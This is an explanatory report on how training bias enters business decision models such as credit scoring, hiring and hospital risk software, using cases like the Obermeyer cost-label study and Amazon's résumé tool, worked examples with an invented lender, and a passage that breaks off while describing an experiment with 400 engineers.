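# Training bias in business decision systems and how to anticipate its effects on people

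## How a model trained on past records comes to make biased decisions

Training bias is a systematic error, or an unjustified difference between groups, in a machine-learning model's outputs that is caused by the model's training data or its builders' choices. It matters in business because companies use these models to decide who gets a loan, a job interview, an insurance price or a work shift. The decision subject is the person the system makes a decision about. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, whether it built the model or bought it.

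Scoring people by formula is older than machine learning. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), lenders introduced statistical scoring in the mid-twentieth century partly to remove the prejudice of credit managers, who had relied on their own judgement and often held false beliefs about women's ability to handle money. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates an applicant's creditworthiness "mechanically", based on key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. Machine learning does the same with far more inputs, sometimes thousands, and with formulas too complex for a person to write by hand.

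### From past records to a decision

A lender that wants to automate loan approval starts with files on past borrowers. Each file holds inputs, such as income, debts and occupation, and a label, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. For a loan, the label is usually whether the borrower repaid. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) follows a loan-approval system of this kind from data collection to daily use. In its example, a team with 1,000 files trains the model on 600, uses 100 to choose between versions, and keeps 300 for a final test.

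Training adjusts the numbers in a formula *f* so that its predictions fit past records. For each past borrower, the software computes a prediction *f*(*x*) from the person's inputs *x* and compares it with the label *y*, which records what the borrower did. It then adjusts the numbers to make the average of *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over all the records as small as possible, where *J* is a penalty that grows as the prediction departs from the label. This average has no term for fairness unless the builders add one, and training treats the labels as correct. Because the average covers everyone, a group with few records has little influence on the result.

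The finished model gives each new applicant a score, typically a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of repayment. Someone still has to choose a cut-off. Suppose a loan earns the lender $300 if the borrower repays and costs it $1,200 if the borrower defaults. Lending to a person whose chance of repayment is *p* is then profitable on average only when 300*p* is greater than 1,200(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.8, the lender refuses applicants who score 0.79, even though 79 out of every 100 of them would have repaid if the scores are accurate. If the lender raises the cut-off, it will have fewer defaults but refuse more people who would have repaid. Suresh and Guttag note that applicants may worry most about wrongful refusals, and lenders about unpaid loans.

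At some companies, the result takes effect without human review. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited a large US online lender whose software both approved loans and set their interest rates this way. At other companies, the score goes to a loan officer, who makes the final decision.

Hiring models work in the same way. The inputs come from a résumé or an application form, the score ranks new candidates, and the cut-off may simply be the number of interview slots. The label might be "was hired" or a manager's rating of an earlier candidate. Unlike loan repayment, which is the borrower's own action, both of these labels are the company's judgments of the candidate. A model that predicts past ratings very accurately will therefore reproduce the raters' prejudices with the same accuracy.

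### Statistical bias, group differences and unfairness

The word "bias" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. In statistics, it means error that leans in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is biased, while one whose readings vary evenly around the true weight is only noisy. In an earlier version of their paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), Suresh and Guttag apply this distinction to training data: with enough records, random noise averages out, but error that differs between groups stays in the model.

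A difference between groups is not enough to show that a model is biased. If a lender approves 60% of the men who apply and 50% of the women, the gap may come from statistical bias in the model or from real differences in income or debt. Default rates can also be misleading. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's risk exactly and approves everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most approved applicants in one town have a 2% risk and most in another have an 8% risk, the second town's default rate will be about four times as high, even though the lender applied the same standard to everyone.

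An error or a difference is unfair if its effects on people are judged unacceptable. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software package for measuring group differences, defines unfair behaviour by its harm to people rather than by its causes or the intentions behind it. It does so because prejudice in the data, limited data and poor design often occur together and make one another worse, which makes them hard to separate. According to the guide, people also disagree about what is fair, and no formula will settle the disagreement.

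The Apple Card dispute shows why these ideas should be kept separate. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur reported on Twitter that the card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. The New York regulator then analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination, and that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage, so the twentyfold gap did not show that the model had misjudged women.

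The finding also did not show that credit scoring is fair, as the New York State Department of Financial Services made clear. A comparison of women and men with equivalent credit records cannot detect unfairness in the records themselves. Income, assets and credit history all partly reflect earlier discrimination. Payday lenders, who make small, expensive short-term loans, typically do not report repaid loans, but unpaid ones frequently appear in credit reports. People who depend on such loans can therefore damage a credit record more easily than they can build one.

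The audit by Coots and colleagues found a statistical error that a comparison of approval rates would not have revealed. The researchers compared yearly returns on 79,251 loans that the lender made in 2019. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. If a lender prices risk accurately, returns should be roughly equal across groups. This lender aimed for somewhat higher returns on riskier loans, which makes the low returns from Black and male borrowers harder to explain as accurate pricing. The researchers attribute the gaps at least partly to the risk model, which underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. On average, women paid more for credit than their true risk warranted.

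That model made the error even though it never received anyone's race or gender as an input. The direction of the error seems well supported, but its exact size is less certain because the lender withheld its actual risk score. The researchers had to rebuild the score from the same inputs and estimate race and gender largely from names. Default rates at any given interest rate, which came from the lender's own loans, showed an error in the same direction.

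### Six ways for bias to enter

Bias can enter at every stage between the first record and the last decision. These are the six main kinds, in the order in which a project meets them:

- Historical bias is past inequality that accurate data faithfully record, such as lower incomes that stem from earlier discrimination.
- Representation bias is a shortage of examples from some group, or a set of untypical ones, as when a lender has hardly ever lent to recent immigrants.
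- Measurement bias occurs when a label or input captures the intended thing worse for one group than for another, as when supervisors watch one factory more closely and so record more mistakes there.
- Design bias means unequal errors caused by the choice of model, objective or settings, for instance when engineers compress a model and it loses the rarer patterns first.
- Evaluation bias is testing on data or by measures that hide a group's errors, such as a single accuracy figure for all applicants together.
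- Deployment bias is harm from using a model in a way or place it was not built for, as when a company screens software engineers with a model made for hiring nurses.

Suresh and Guttag call design bias "learning bias", and Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali call it "algorithmic bias" in *ECHO*, a method for anticipating the harms of AI systems. Suresh and Guttag also list aggregation bias, which arises when builders fit one formula to groups for whom the same input means different things. It counts as a form of design bias because using a single formula is a modelling choice.

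One project can have several of these problems at once, and it is useful to tell them apart because they need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. A co-worker whose hiring model rates women as less suitable also collects many more women's files, but his model doesn't improve, because its labels are ratings by human assessors and each new file adds another rating of the same kind. The researcher had a representation problem, which more data can fix, while her co-worker had a measurement problem, which more data of the same kind only repeats.

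Representation bias can occur even with perfect sampling. If a group makes up 5% of the population, it will also make up 5% of a faithful sample, so the model will have less data to learn from about that group than about everyone else.

### What the harm consists of

An allocative harm is the loss of an opportunity or a resource. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, divides these harms into opportunity loss, such as a refused mortgage or a missed interview, and economic loss, such as a higher price for the same product. Most disputes over lending and hiring models concern allocative harms, which are comparatively easy to count because companies record whom they accept and what they charge.

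A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some people than for others, even if it withholds nothing from them. Speech recognition is the standard example. One study that the review cites found word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. People whose speech the software mistranscribes have to repeat themselves or change how they talk, and some feel that nobody built the product with them in mind. A company that looks only at its accept and reject decisions will miss these harms.

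Poor service can also lead to lost opportunities. If an employer uses software to transcribe video applications, a candidate with an unfamiliar accent may miss out on an interview because of a bad transcript.

### Why forecast before release

Early in a project, a team can choose another label, collect different records or drop the idea and lose only some planning time. Later, the company has already paid for the software, trained its staff and promised a launch date. The main argument Tantalaki and colleagues give for anticipating harm early is that fundamental change becomes harder as an organisation commits resources during development.

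The Apple Card launch is a mild example. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, faced internal deadlines and pressure to launch by a particular date, and the regulator judged that it seemed unprepared for customers to be surprised by their credit limits. The bank could easily have foreseen that some applicants would want an explanation, but its original policy made customers wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms. It dropped the wait soon after the complaints became public, so it could evidently have managed without it from the start.

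Forecasts are least certain at this stage because the team has not yet seen the applicants, who may differ from the people in the training records. The team also does not know how staff will use the scores. Fairlearn's guide gives the example of loan officers who talk less with clients and colleagues once an algorithm supplies a recommendation.

Expected benefits can also fail to appear. In the months after the launch, Goldman Sachs gave some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance, based on their past purchases of Apple devices. It ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its credit decisions more accurate. For such reasons, Tantalaki and colleagues treat early forecasting as a way to explore plausible effects rather than predict the future. A team at this stage can often say what might go wrong and for whom, but it should be much more hesitant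 about estimating how often.

### An invented lender

Real cases rarely include all the facts needed to work through the arithmetic, so this example uses an invented lender. It has 10,000 applicants, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. In each group, 70% would repay a loan.

| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 5,600 | 2,400 |
| B | 2,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
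| Both | 10,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 |

The example assumes that 70% of each group would repay, so that differences in repayment cannot explain a gap in approvals. A model that could pick out exactly the people who would repay would approve the same share of each group. If the lender's model approves a clearly smaller share of group B, the fault must lie in the records, the model or the way the lender uses it.

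No real lender knows the 70%, because a lender sees repayment only from people it lent to. Researchers call this problem selective labels. If the invented lender had turned away half of group B, it would have no repayment record for 1,000 people, and the 1,000 it accepted would probably not be typical of those it rejected. The credit industry usually works around this with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as filling in or extrapolating the missing outcomes from those of accepted borrowers. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that checking these guesses properly requires a sample in which rejected applicants have real outcomes too. To get one, a lender would have to lend to people it would normally refuse.

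## Choosing what to predict and checking the training data

A company's records rarely contain exactly what it wants to predict. A lender wants customers who can afford their loans, and an employer wants people who will do the job well, but a model can learn only from recorded outcomes. The model's builders therefore choose a recorded outcome, called the label, as a proxy for the goal. If the label matches the goal less closely for one group than for another, the model's predictions will too.

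Builders can check their data in the order they make their choices: what the business wants, which label stands for it, who recorded the label, who is missing from the data, and which inputs reveal group membership. These checks require access to the training records, so a company that buys a language model whose training data it cannot inspect needs other tests.

### From a goal to a label

Each lender has to define default. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and counted a loan as bad once the borrower had been behind for at least three months in a row. Under that rule, someone who lost a job, missed four payments and later repaid everything gets the same label as someone who never paid. A one-month rule would also count people who fall behind briefly because their wages arrive irregularly. If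 such people are more common in one group, the definition creates part of the difference in default rates between the groups.

In hiring, length of employment looks more objective than a manager's rating, but people also leave because colleagues treat them badly.

It helps to write the goal down in one sentence and then ask for which people the label would not match it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which its authors tried out on models that predict hospital readmission, has users consider a medical version of this question, whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The checklist includes the question because of a well-known failure.

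### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients with the greatest needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one widely used product underestimated the needs of Black patients. The industry estimated at the time that such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year.

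The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. This seemed reasonable because sicker patients generally cost more and insurance claims already contain the figures. The software did not use race as an input.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, and compared patients who had the same score. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at any given score. The researchers needed these measurements because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so diagnoses alone might have misled them.

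The label explains the gap. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. All the patients had insurance, but insurance does not pay for time off work or travel to the clinic. The researchers also cite evidence that Black patients trust doctors less and that doctors treat them differently. Using cost as the label introduced measurement bias, because cost reflected the care people received, which was a worse guide to need for Black patients than for White patients.

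A test against the software's own label, cost, would have missed the bias, because the software predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The software was unfair about health because it predicted cost well.

Of the patients above the automatic threshold, 17.7% were Black. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share rose to 46.5%. Doctors also had a say in who joined the programme, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors'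 judgement corrected very little of the disparity.

To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data and changed only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
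| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, but the selected patients accounted for less of the spending. That is a fairly weak objection to the change, even from a hospital that cares only about finding expensive patients, because the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises and increase spending on routine care. Total cost was therefore a doubtful label even for the financial goal.

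The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was a test on existing records, and when the paper came out, the improvement was still to come in a future version of the product.

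*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* later returned to the same case with AEquity, a method that aims to make such faults easier to find. AEquity identified the least biased of the three outcomes using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available. It can only compare recorded outcomes, so a company that stores only cost could not use it to find a less biased alternative.

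### Who recorded the label

A sensible label can still contain mistakes. Suppose the invented lender has records of 10,000 past borrowers, with the same mix of groups as its applicants, and 30% of each group truly defaulted. Most people in group A repay by automatic transfer. Many in group B pay cash at local shops, which sometimes forward the payment late. As a result, the lender's software wrongly records a default for 10% of the group B borrowers who repaid.

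| Group | Borrowers | True defaults | Good payers recorded as defaulters | Recorded defaults | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 | 30% |
| B | 2,000 | 600 | 140 | 740 | 37% |

Group B's recorded default rate is 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 37%. Borrowers in the two groups are equally reliable, so the seven-point gap comes entirely from bookkeeping.

The effect at the cut-off is larger than seven points. If the mistakes fall evenly on group B's good payers, a person in that group whose true chance of repaying is *p* has only a 0.9*p* chance of being recorded as having repaid. A model that fits these records perfectly will give that person a score of 0.9*p*. The lender's cut-off is 0.8, so an applicant from group B needs a true chance of at least 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 89%, while an applicant from group A needs 80%. The lender will refuse everyone in group B whose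 true chance is between 80% and 89%, although each of those loans would have been profitable on average.

Suppose the lender keeps 30% of its records for a final test, as careful builders do. About 600 of these belong to group B. The model predicts that 37% of them will default, and the records show about 222 defaults, which is 37%. The model appears accurate for both groups. Every measure that uses these labels will have the same weakness, because the fault is in both the predictions and the labels used to check them. The lender can see from the test that the groups differ, but not whether the cause lies with the borrowers or the software.

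Evidence from outside the records can reveal false defaults. In a few days, the lender could draw 100 recorded defaults from each group and compare them with the shops' receipts. Of group B's 740 recorded defaults, 140 are false, so the lender would find about 19 false defaults in group B's sample and none in group A's. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when they compared risk scores with laboratory results instead of bills.

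### Who is missing or barely visible

Some people appear in the records, but with little information about them. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) found that credit scores predicted default risk less precisely for minority and low-income US mortgage applicants. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business account of the study, scores for people in the bottom fifth of income were about 10% less predictive than those for people who earned more. Many had "thin" files, with few past loans and hardly any credit cards, and one or two blemishes on such a file made their risk especially hard to judge.

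Imprecise scores hurt good payers even when the scores are not too high or too low on average. In an extreme case, the invented lender knows only that 70% of a group of applicants would repay. The best score it can give each of them is 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.8, it refuses them all, including the 70% who would have repaid. Unlike applicants with detailed files, these people cannot show that they are safer than average.

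A better formula does not seem to solve this. Blattner and Nelson tested scoring models tuned specifically to minority and low-income borrowers, and the scores were still less accurate because the information was missing from the files.

Refused applicants have no recorded outcome, and this problem, known as selective labels, can affect most of the people a model will have to assess. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses applications from 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications, so it could observe repayment for about one application in seven. It also required a credit score of at least 660 that year, so its records contain no repayment data for people with lower scores.

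The gaps are often larger for some groups than for others. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) describes a German bank where 63.4% of existing customers got the loan they applied for, but only 6.5% of new customers did. The bank could therefore learn from only about 250 of its 3,872 applications from new customers. Employers have the same difficulty. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that a hiring model only learns about the skills of candidates who were hired.

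Selective labels also distort comparisons between groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure unfairness only among accepted people when the measure depends on whether they succeeded. A lender can compare groups' selection rates because it knows whom it accepted, but it can't directly calculate their true positive rates because it doesn't know how many refused applicants would have repaid.

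Retraining may not help. If a lender refuses everyone in a district, it will never receive the repayments that would prove it wrong. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that repeatedly retraining only on data from accepted people can end arbitrarily far from the stable model that complete data would produce, even if the model doesn't influence how people behave.

### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

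Reject inference, the usual workaround, fills in the missing outcomes with estimates, so the result depends heavily on those estimates. Suppose the invented lender accepted 1,000 of group B's 2,000 applicants, and 850 of them repaid. If everyone had received a loan, 1,400 would have repaid, including 550 of those refused, so the group's true repayment rate is 70%. The lender will estimate 85% if it assumes the refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as the accepted ones, and 42.5% if it assumes they would all have defaulted.

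Most methods assume that if two applicants have the same file and the lender accepted only one, they were equally likely to repay. This is plausible when software made every past decision from the recorded inputs, but it fails when loan officers overruled the score for reasons they did not record. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of an officer who manually rejects applicants with a court judgment for debt. Other methods allow for unrecorded reasons, but they must assume how those reasons relate to repayment. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) warns that in this case the estimates rest entirely on expert judgement and nobody can test whether the chosen model is appropriate.

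Monedo could check this unusually well because it had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some from people it would normally have refused. In this sample 66% of the loans went bad, compared with 39% of those the company had approved in the usual way. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with nine corrections and tested them on the random sample. The table shows some of the results, as the average share of bad loans when the model approves between 20% and 40% of applicants.

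| Method | What it assumes about refused applicants | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Accepted borrowers are a good enough guide | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | None would have repaid | 31.4% |
| Use a credit bureau's score | The outside score is right about them | 25.1% |
| Hard cut-off | The existing model's predictions are right about them | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | They are riskier than accepted people with similar scores, by an amount the lender chooses | 24.0% |
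| Reweighting | Similar accepted borrowers can represent them | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | The model's most confident guesses about some of them are right | 22.1% |

Across four measures of performance, five of the nine corrections ranked below making no correction. The researchers' own method ranked best, but it lowered the share of bad loans by less than two percentage points. The researchers conclude that reject inference has modest potential. The evidence comes from one lender of small loans with a very high default rate, so the ranking might differ at an ordinary bank.

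The more serious danger is that the model looks better than it is. In a simulation by the same researchers, a test on accepted applicants suggested that 1.4% of approved borrowers would default. A test on a representative sample of all applicants put the figure at about 21%. The researchers propose including refused applicants in the test, assigning them outcomes at random according to their estimated risk, and averaging the results over many repetitions. On Monedo's data, this reduced the typical error in a standard measure of ranking accuracy (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect) from 0.12 to 0.01. The method still needs a reasonable estimate of the risk of refused applicants, but in simulations even a poor estimate was better than leaving them out.

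A less expensive check is to score refused applicants with the existing model. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit for small businesses in Malaysia, scores 264 rejected applicants with a model built on approved ones. This can show whether past refusals match the model's scores, but they will also match if both reflect the same mistake.

Another statistical method uses a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence on the lender's decision. Suppose that among accepted borrowers, 60% of good payers and 20% of defaulters have this characteristic. If 40% of refused applicants have it, half of them would have repaid, because an even mixture of the two groups gives 40%. The estimate is unreliable when the characteristic is only weakly related to repayment. If 41% of good payers and 40% of defaulters had it, a rise from 40% to 41% among refused applicants would change the estimated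 share who would have repaid from none to all.

Bücker shows why lenders rarely have a characteristic that predicts repayment without affecting the decision. A scorecard exists to predict repayment, so anything in the file that predicts it will normally affect the decision too. The German bank he studied recorded 13 characteristics for 9,780 applications. An earlier analysis he co-authored had relied on the number of months at the current address, which turned out to have almost no connection with repayment. He could not tell from the data whether a good payer's odds of acceptance were 1.6 times a bad payer's or more than 600,000 times. He also found no suitable characteristic in 1.84 million LendingClub applications from 2014.

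An exception is possible when a characteristic affects risk in a way the scorecard cannot represent, such as when both very low and very high values are risky but the formula allows only a straight line. To recognise such a case, a lender would need to know the outcomes that are missing. Bücker also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, which found that reject inference can raise a model's accuracy over repeated retraining while its recall, the share of relevant cases it catches, falls sharply, so a lender that tracked only accuracy would think the method was working.

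### Inputs that reveal group membership

Amazon's abandoned résumé tool is the usual example of historical bias in hiring. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five unnamed people. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, using résumés that the company had received over ten years. The models recognised some 50,000 terms and gave candidates one to five stars. Most of the résumés came from men, which accurately reflected a male-dominated industry.

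By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was not treating women and men alike for technical jobs. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. It also gave higher scores to résumés with verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Engineers made the models neutral towards the terms they had found, but the models might still sort candidates by other terms.

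Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, that software that looks for résumés resembling earlier ones is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. This probably explains the tool's bias, though Dastin does not specify what the model was trained to predict. The word "women's" would count against a candidate only if résumés containing it had done worse in the past, or if the model gave higher scores to résumés resembling those of a mostly male group; a shortage of women would not be enough by itself.

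Bias was only one reason the tool failed. It also often recommended unqualified people, and its results seemed almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. By the time of the report, Amazon was using a much reduced version to remove duplicate profiles from databases, and a new team was trying automated screening again with a focus on diversity.

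When a protected attribute such as race or sex is deleted, other inputs can still carry the same information, as the failed edits illustrate. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address often predicts race fairly accurately and that a person's choice of words may reveal their gender. Race was not an input to the health software in the Obermeyer study or to the online lender's risk model that Coots and colleagues audited.

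Suppose the invented lender deletes group membership but keeps postcodes, and one district is home to 80% of group B (1,600 people) and 5% of group A (400 people). With the faulty labels, the district's recorded default rate is (0.37 × 1,600 + 0.30 × 400) ÷ 2,000 = 35.6%. Everywhere else it is about 30.4%. A model that uses only the postcode will predict an average default rate of 34.6% for group B and 30.6% for group A. More than half of the false seven-point gap remains, and the model now also overestimates the default risk of the 400 people from group A who live in the district.

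A team can look for proxies by trying to predict group membership from the other inputs. Here, guessing "group B" for everyone in the district and "group A" for everyone else would be right for 9,200 of the 10,000 people, compared with 8,000 for guessing "group A" for everyone. A large improvement shows that the inputs reveal the group, but not that the model uses them unfairly. Income, for example, may differ between groups and still predict repayment well.

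Deleting every suspicious input is rarely a good answer. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus point out that most data carry some bias, so builders must either remove everything or keep biased data. In the invented case, the postcode matters only because the labels are wrong. Once the lender corrects them, the district's default rate is 30%, the same as everywhere else, and the postcode alone no longer separates the groups. It therefore makes sense to check the labels before looking for proxies.

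Where the law permits, the team should also keep the protected attribute for testing, even if the model never receives it. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the health software only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race.

### Repairs and what they cost

Relabelling is the most direct fix when the label is wrong. The invented lender has 3,140 recorded defaults. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to compare each one with the payment receipts, checking them all would take about 1,050 hours, or more than half a year of one person's work. The lender should include group A's defaults in the check, because it does not know in advance where the mistakes are. It should also check a sample of recorded repayments in case some of those are wrong. Choosing a new label takes less clerical time but more thought. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that it requires a deep understanding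 of the field and the ability to find the right data and experiment with them.

Reweighting makes some records count for more during training. It costs almost nothing because it needs no new data. The hypothetical lender could count each record from group B four times to give the two groups equal influence. But each of the 140 false defaults would also count four times, so group B's recorded default rate would still be 37%.

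Reweighting is also a weak remedy for selective labels. A lender can give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble refused ones, but only if it has accepted some. In Bücker's data from a German bank, one accepted borrower would have had to represent 307 applicants. After weighting, the data from 9,780 applications held about as much information as 342 unweighted records, so a few unusual borrowers could determine the result.

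Collecting more information is a suitable remedy when applicants' credit files contain little history. An account of Blattner and Nelson's study by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggests making credit records fuller and more varied, perhaps by adding rent payments or bank statements. The lender has to pay for the data, and applicants give up some privacy. The extra data may not improve decisions, though. Goldman Sachs, for example, found that purchases of Apple devices added nothing to its credit decisions.

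Approving a small random sample of applicants the lender would normally refuse is the only one of these repairs that produces the missing repayment outcomes. Suppose the lender approves 200 of the 1,000 refused applicants from group B. About 110 will repay and earn it $300 each, while 90 will default and cost it $1,200 each. The lender loses 90 × $1,200 − 110 × $300 = $75,000. It learns that roughly 55% of refused applicants from this group would repay, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Halving the margin would take 800 loans in total and cost $300,000.

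Ninety of the borrowers would end up with a debt they could not repay and a damaged credit record, which is a reason to keep the loans small and the collection terms lenient. But smaller loans are easier to repay, so the repayment rate may be higher than it would be for full-sized loans. The lender also has to correct its payment records before it starts. Otherwise the software will record 10% of the good payers in the sample as defaulters, and the measured repayment rate will be 49.5% instead of 55%.

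## How builders' own judgement adds bias

Even with correct records, a team has to choose a model's inputs, cut-off and tests, and it makes many of these choices quickly and out of habit. Everyone is prone to systematic errors that come from mental shortcuts, which psychologists call "cognitive biases". According to *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024), researchers have identified more than 180 of them.

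A builder's cognitive bias, which is a fault in their reasoning, often does no harm to applicants. It leads to training bias, a fault in the model's outputs, only when it results in a choice that affects one group more than another.

### Four habits and the choices they affect

Availability is the habit of judging how common or important something is by how easily examples come to mind, and it can affect which inputs a team chooses. Suppose the invented lender's team lists the signs of a reliable borrower. Its members think of their own finances and suggest mortgages, credit cards and automatic transfers, which are all already in the lender's database. Nobody suggests receipts from the local shops where many people in group B pay in cash. The model will then have much more detailed evidence about group A than about group B. Vakali and Tantalaki link this habit to the "streetlight effect",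 the tendency to search only where looking is easiest.

Anchoring means staying too close to a starting figure. The lender's cut-off is 0.8 because a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $1,200. Suppose it introduces a loan that also earns $300 but loses only $600 in a default. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the new loan breaks even when 300*p* = 600(1 − *p*), which gives a cut-off of about 0.67. The team starts from 0.8 and lowers it only to 0.75, because that already feels like a big step. Applicants with so little credit history that they all score 0.7 are still refused, although lending to them would earn an average of 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $600 = $30 per loan. A team can also anchor on the previous model's accuracy. If a new model is slightly more accurate, the team may be satisfied without checking whether accuracy improved for both groups.

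Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief. It often affects validation, the stage at which a team checks its model. The lender's faulty payment records show a default rate of 37% for group B and 30% for group A. A team that expects group B to be riskier will see that the model agrees with the records and stop checking. If the records had shown 37% for group A, the same team might have asked for the shops' receipts and found the mistake.

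Confirmation bias can also influence which test a team reports. Suppose there are five reasonable ways to test for a gap between groups, and each has a 20% chance of missing a real one. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one misses the gap is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A team that keeps testing until it gets a reassuring answer will therefore usually get one. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) found, using the example of predicting public health insurance coverage, that choices about how to evaluate a single model could greatly change its measured fairness.

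Automation bias is excessive trust in a computer's output. Builders can show it when they use software that writes code, as in the usual example of a loan officer who follows a score without question. Suppose a coding assistant adds a line that deletes every record with no employer's name, and the builder accepts it because the program runs. If the name is missing for 5% of group A (400 of 8,000 people) and 30% of group B (600 of 2,000), 9,000 records remain, and group B's share falls from 20% to 15.6%. The deleted records probably include many self-employed people, so the model will have few examples of them to learn from.

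### An experiment with 400 engineers

Vakali and Tantalaki use psychology and known cases to link mental habits to modelling faults, but they do not measure how much bias each habit causes. To separate bias that comes from builders from bias that comes from the data, researchers need many builders to do the same task under different conditions, and they need to know the right answers. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran such an experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers.

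Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from the kind of personal information found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 new people. The data came from a survey of adult skills by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Everyone in the data had taken a maths test, so the researchers could compare all 8.2 million predictions with real results and avoid the problem of selective labels.

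Most of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. They had an average of 1.2 years of work experience. Another 60 were freelancers whom the researchers hired online, and they averaged 3.9 years. The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups.

| Group | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrepresentative sample | None |
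| Better data | Representative sample | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guidance | Unrepresentative sample | The same reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples |

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), in the trial's registration, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, describe the unrepresentative sample as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. The researchers judged every program on a representative population, so engineers with the unrepresentative sample had a reason to correct for it. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses based on accuracy, and students' grades depended on it. The researchers also randomly assigned students one of two pass marks and one of two amounts of extra credit to test whether stronger incentives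 would reduce bias.

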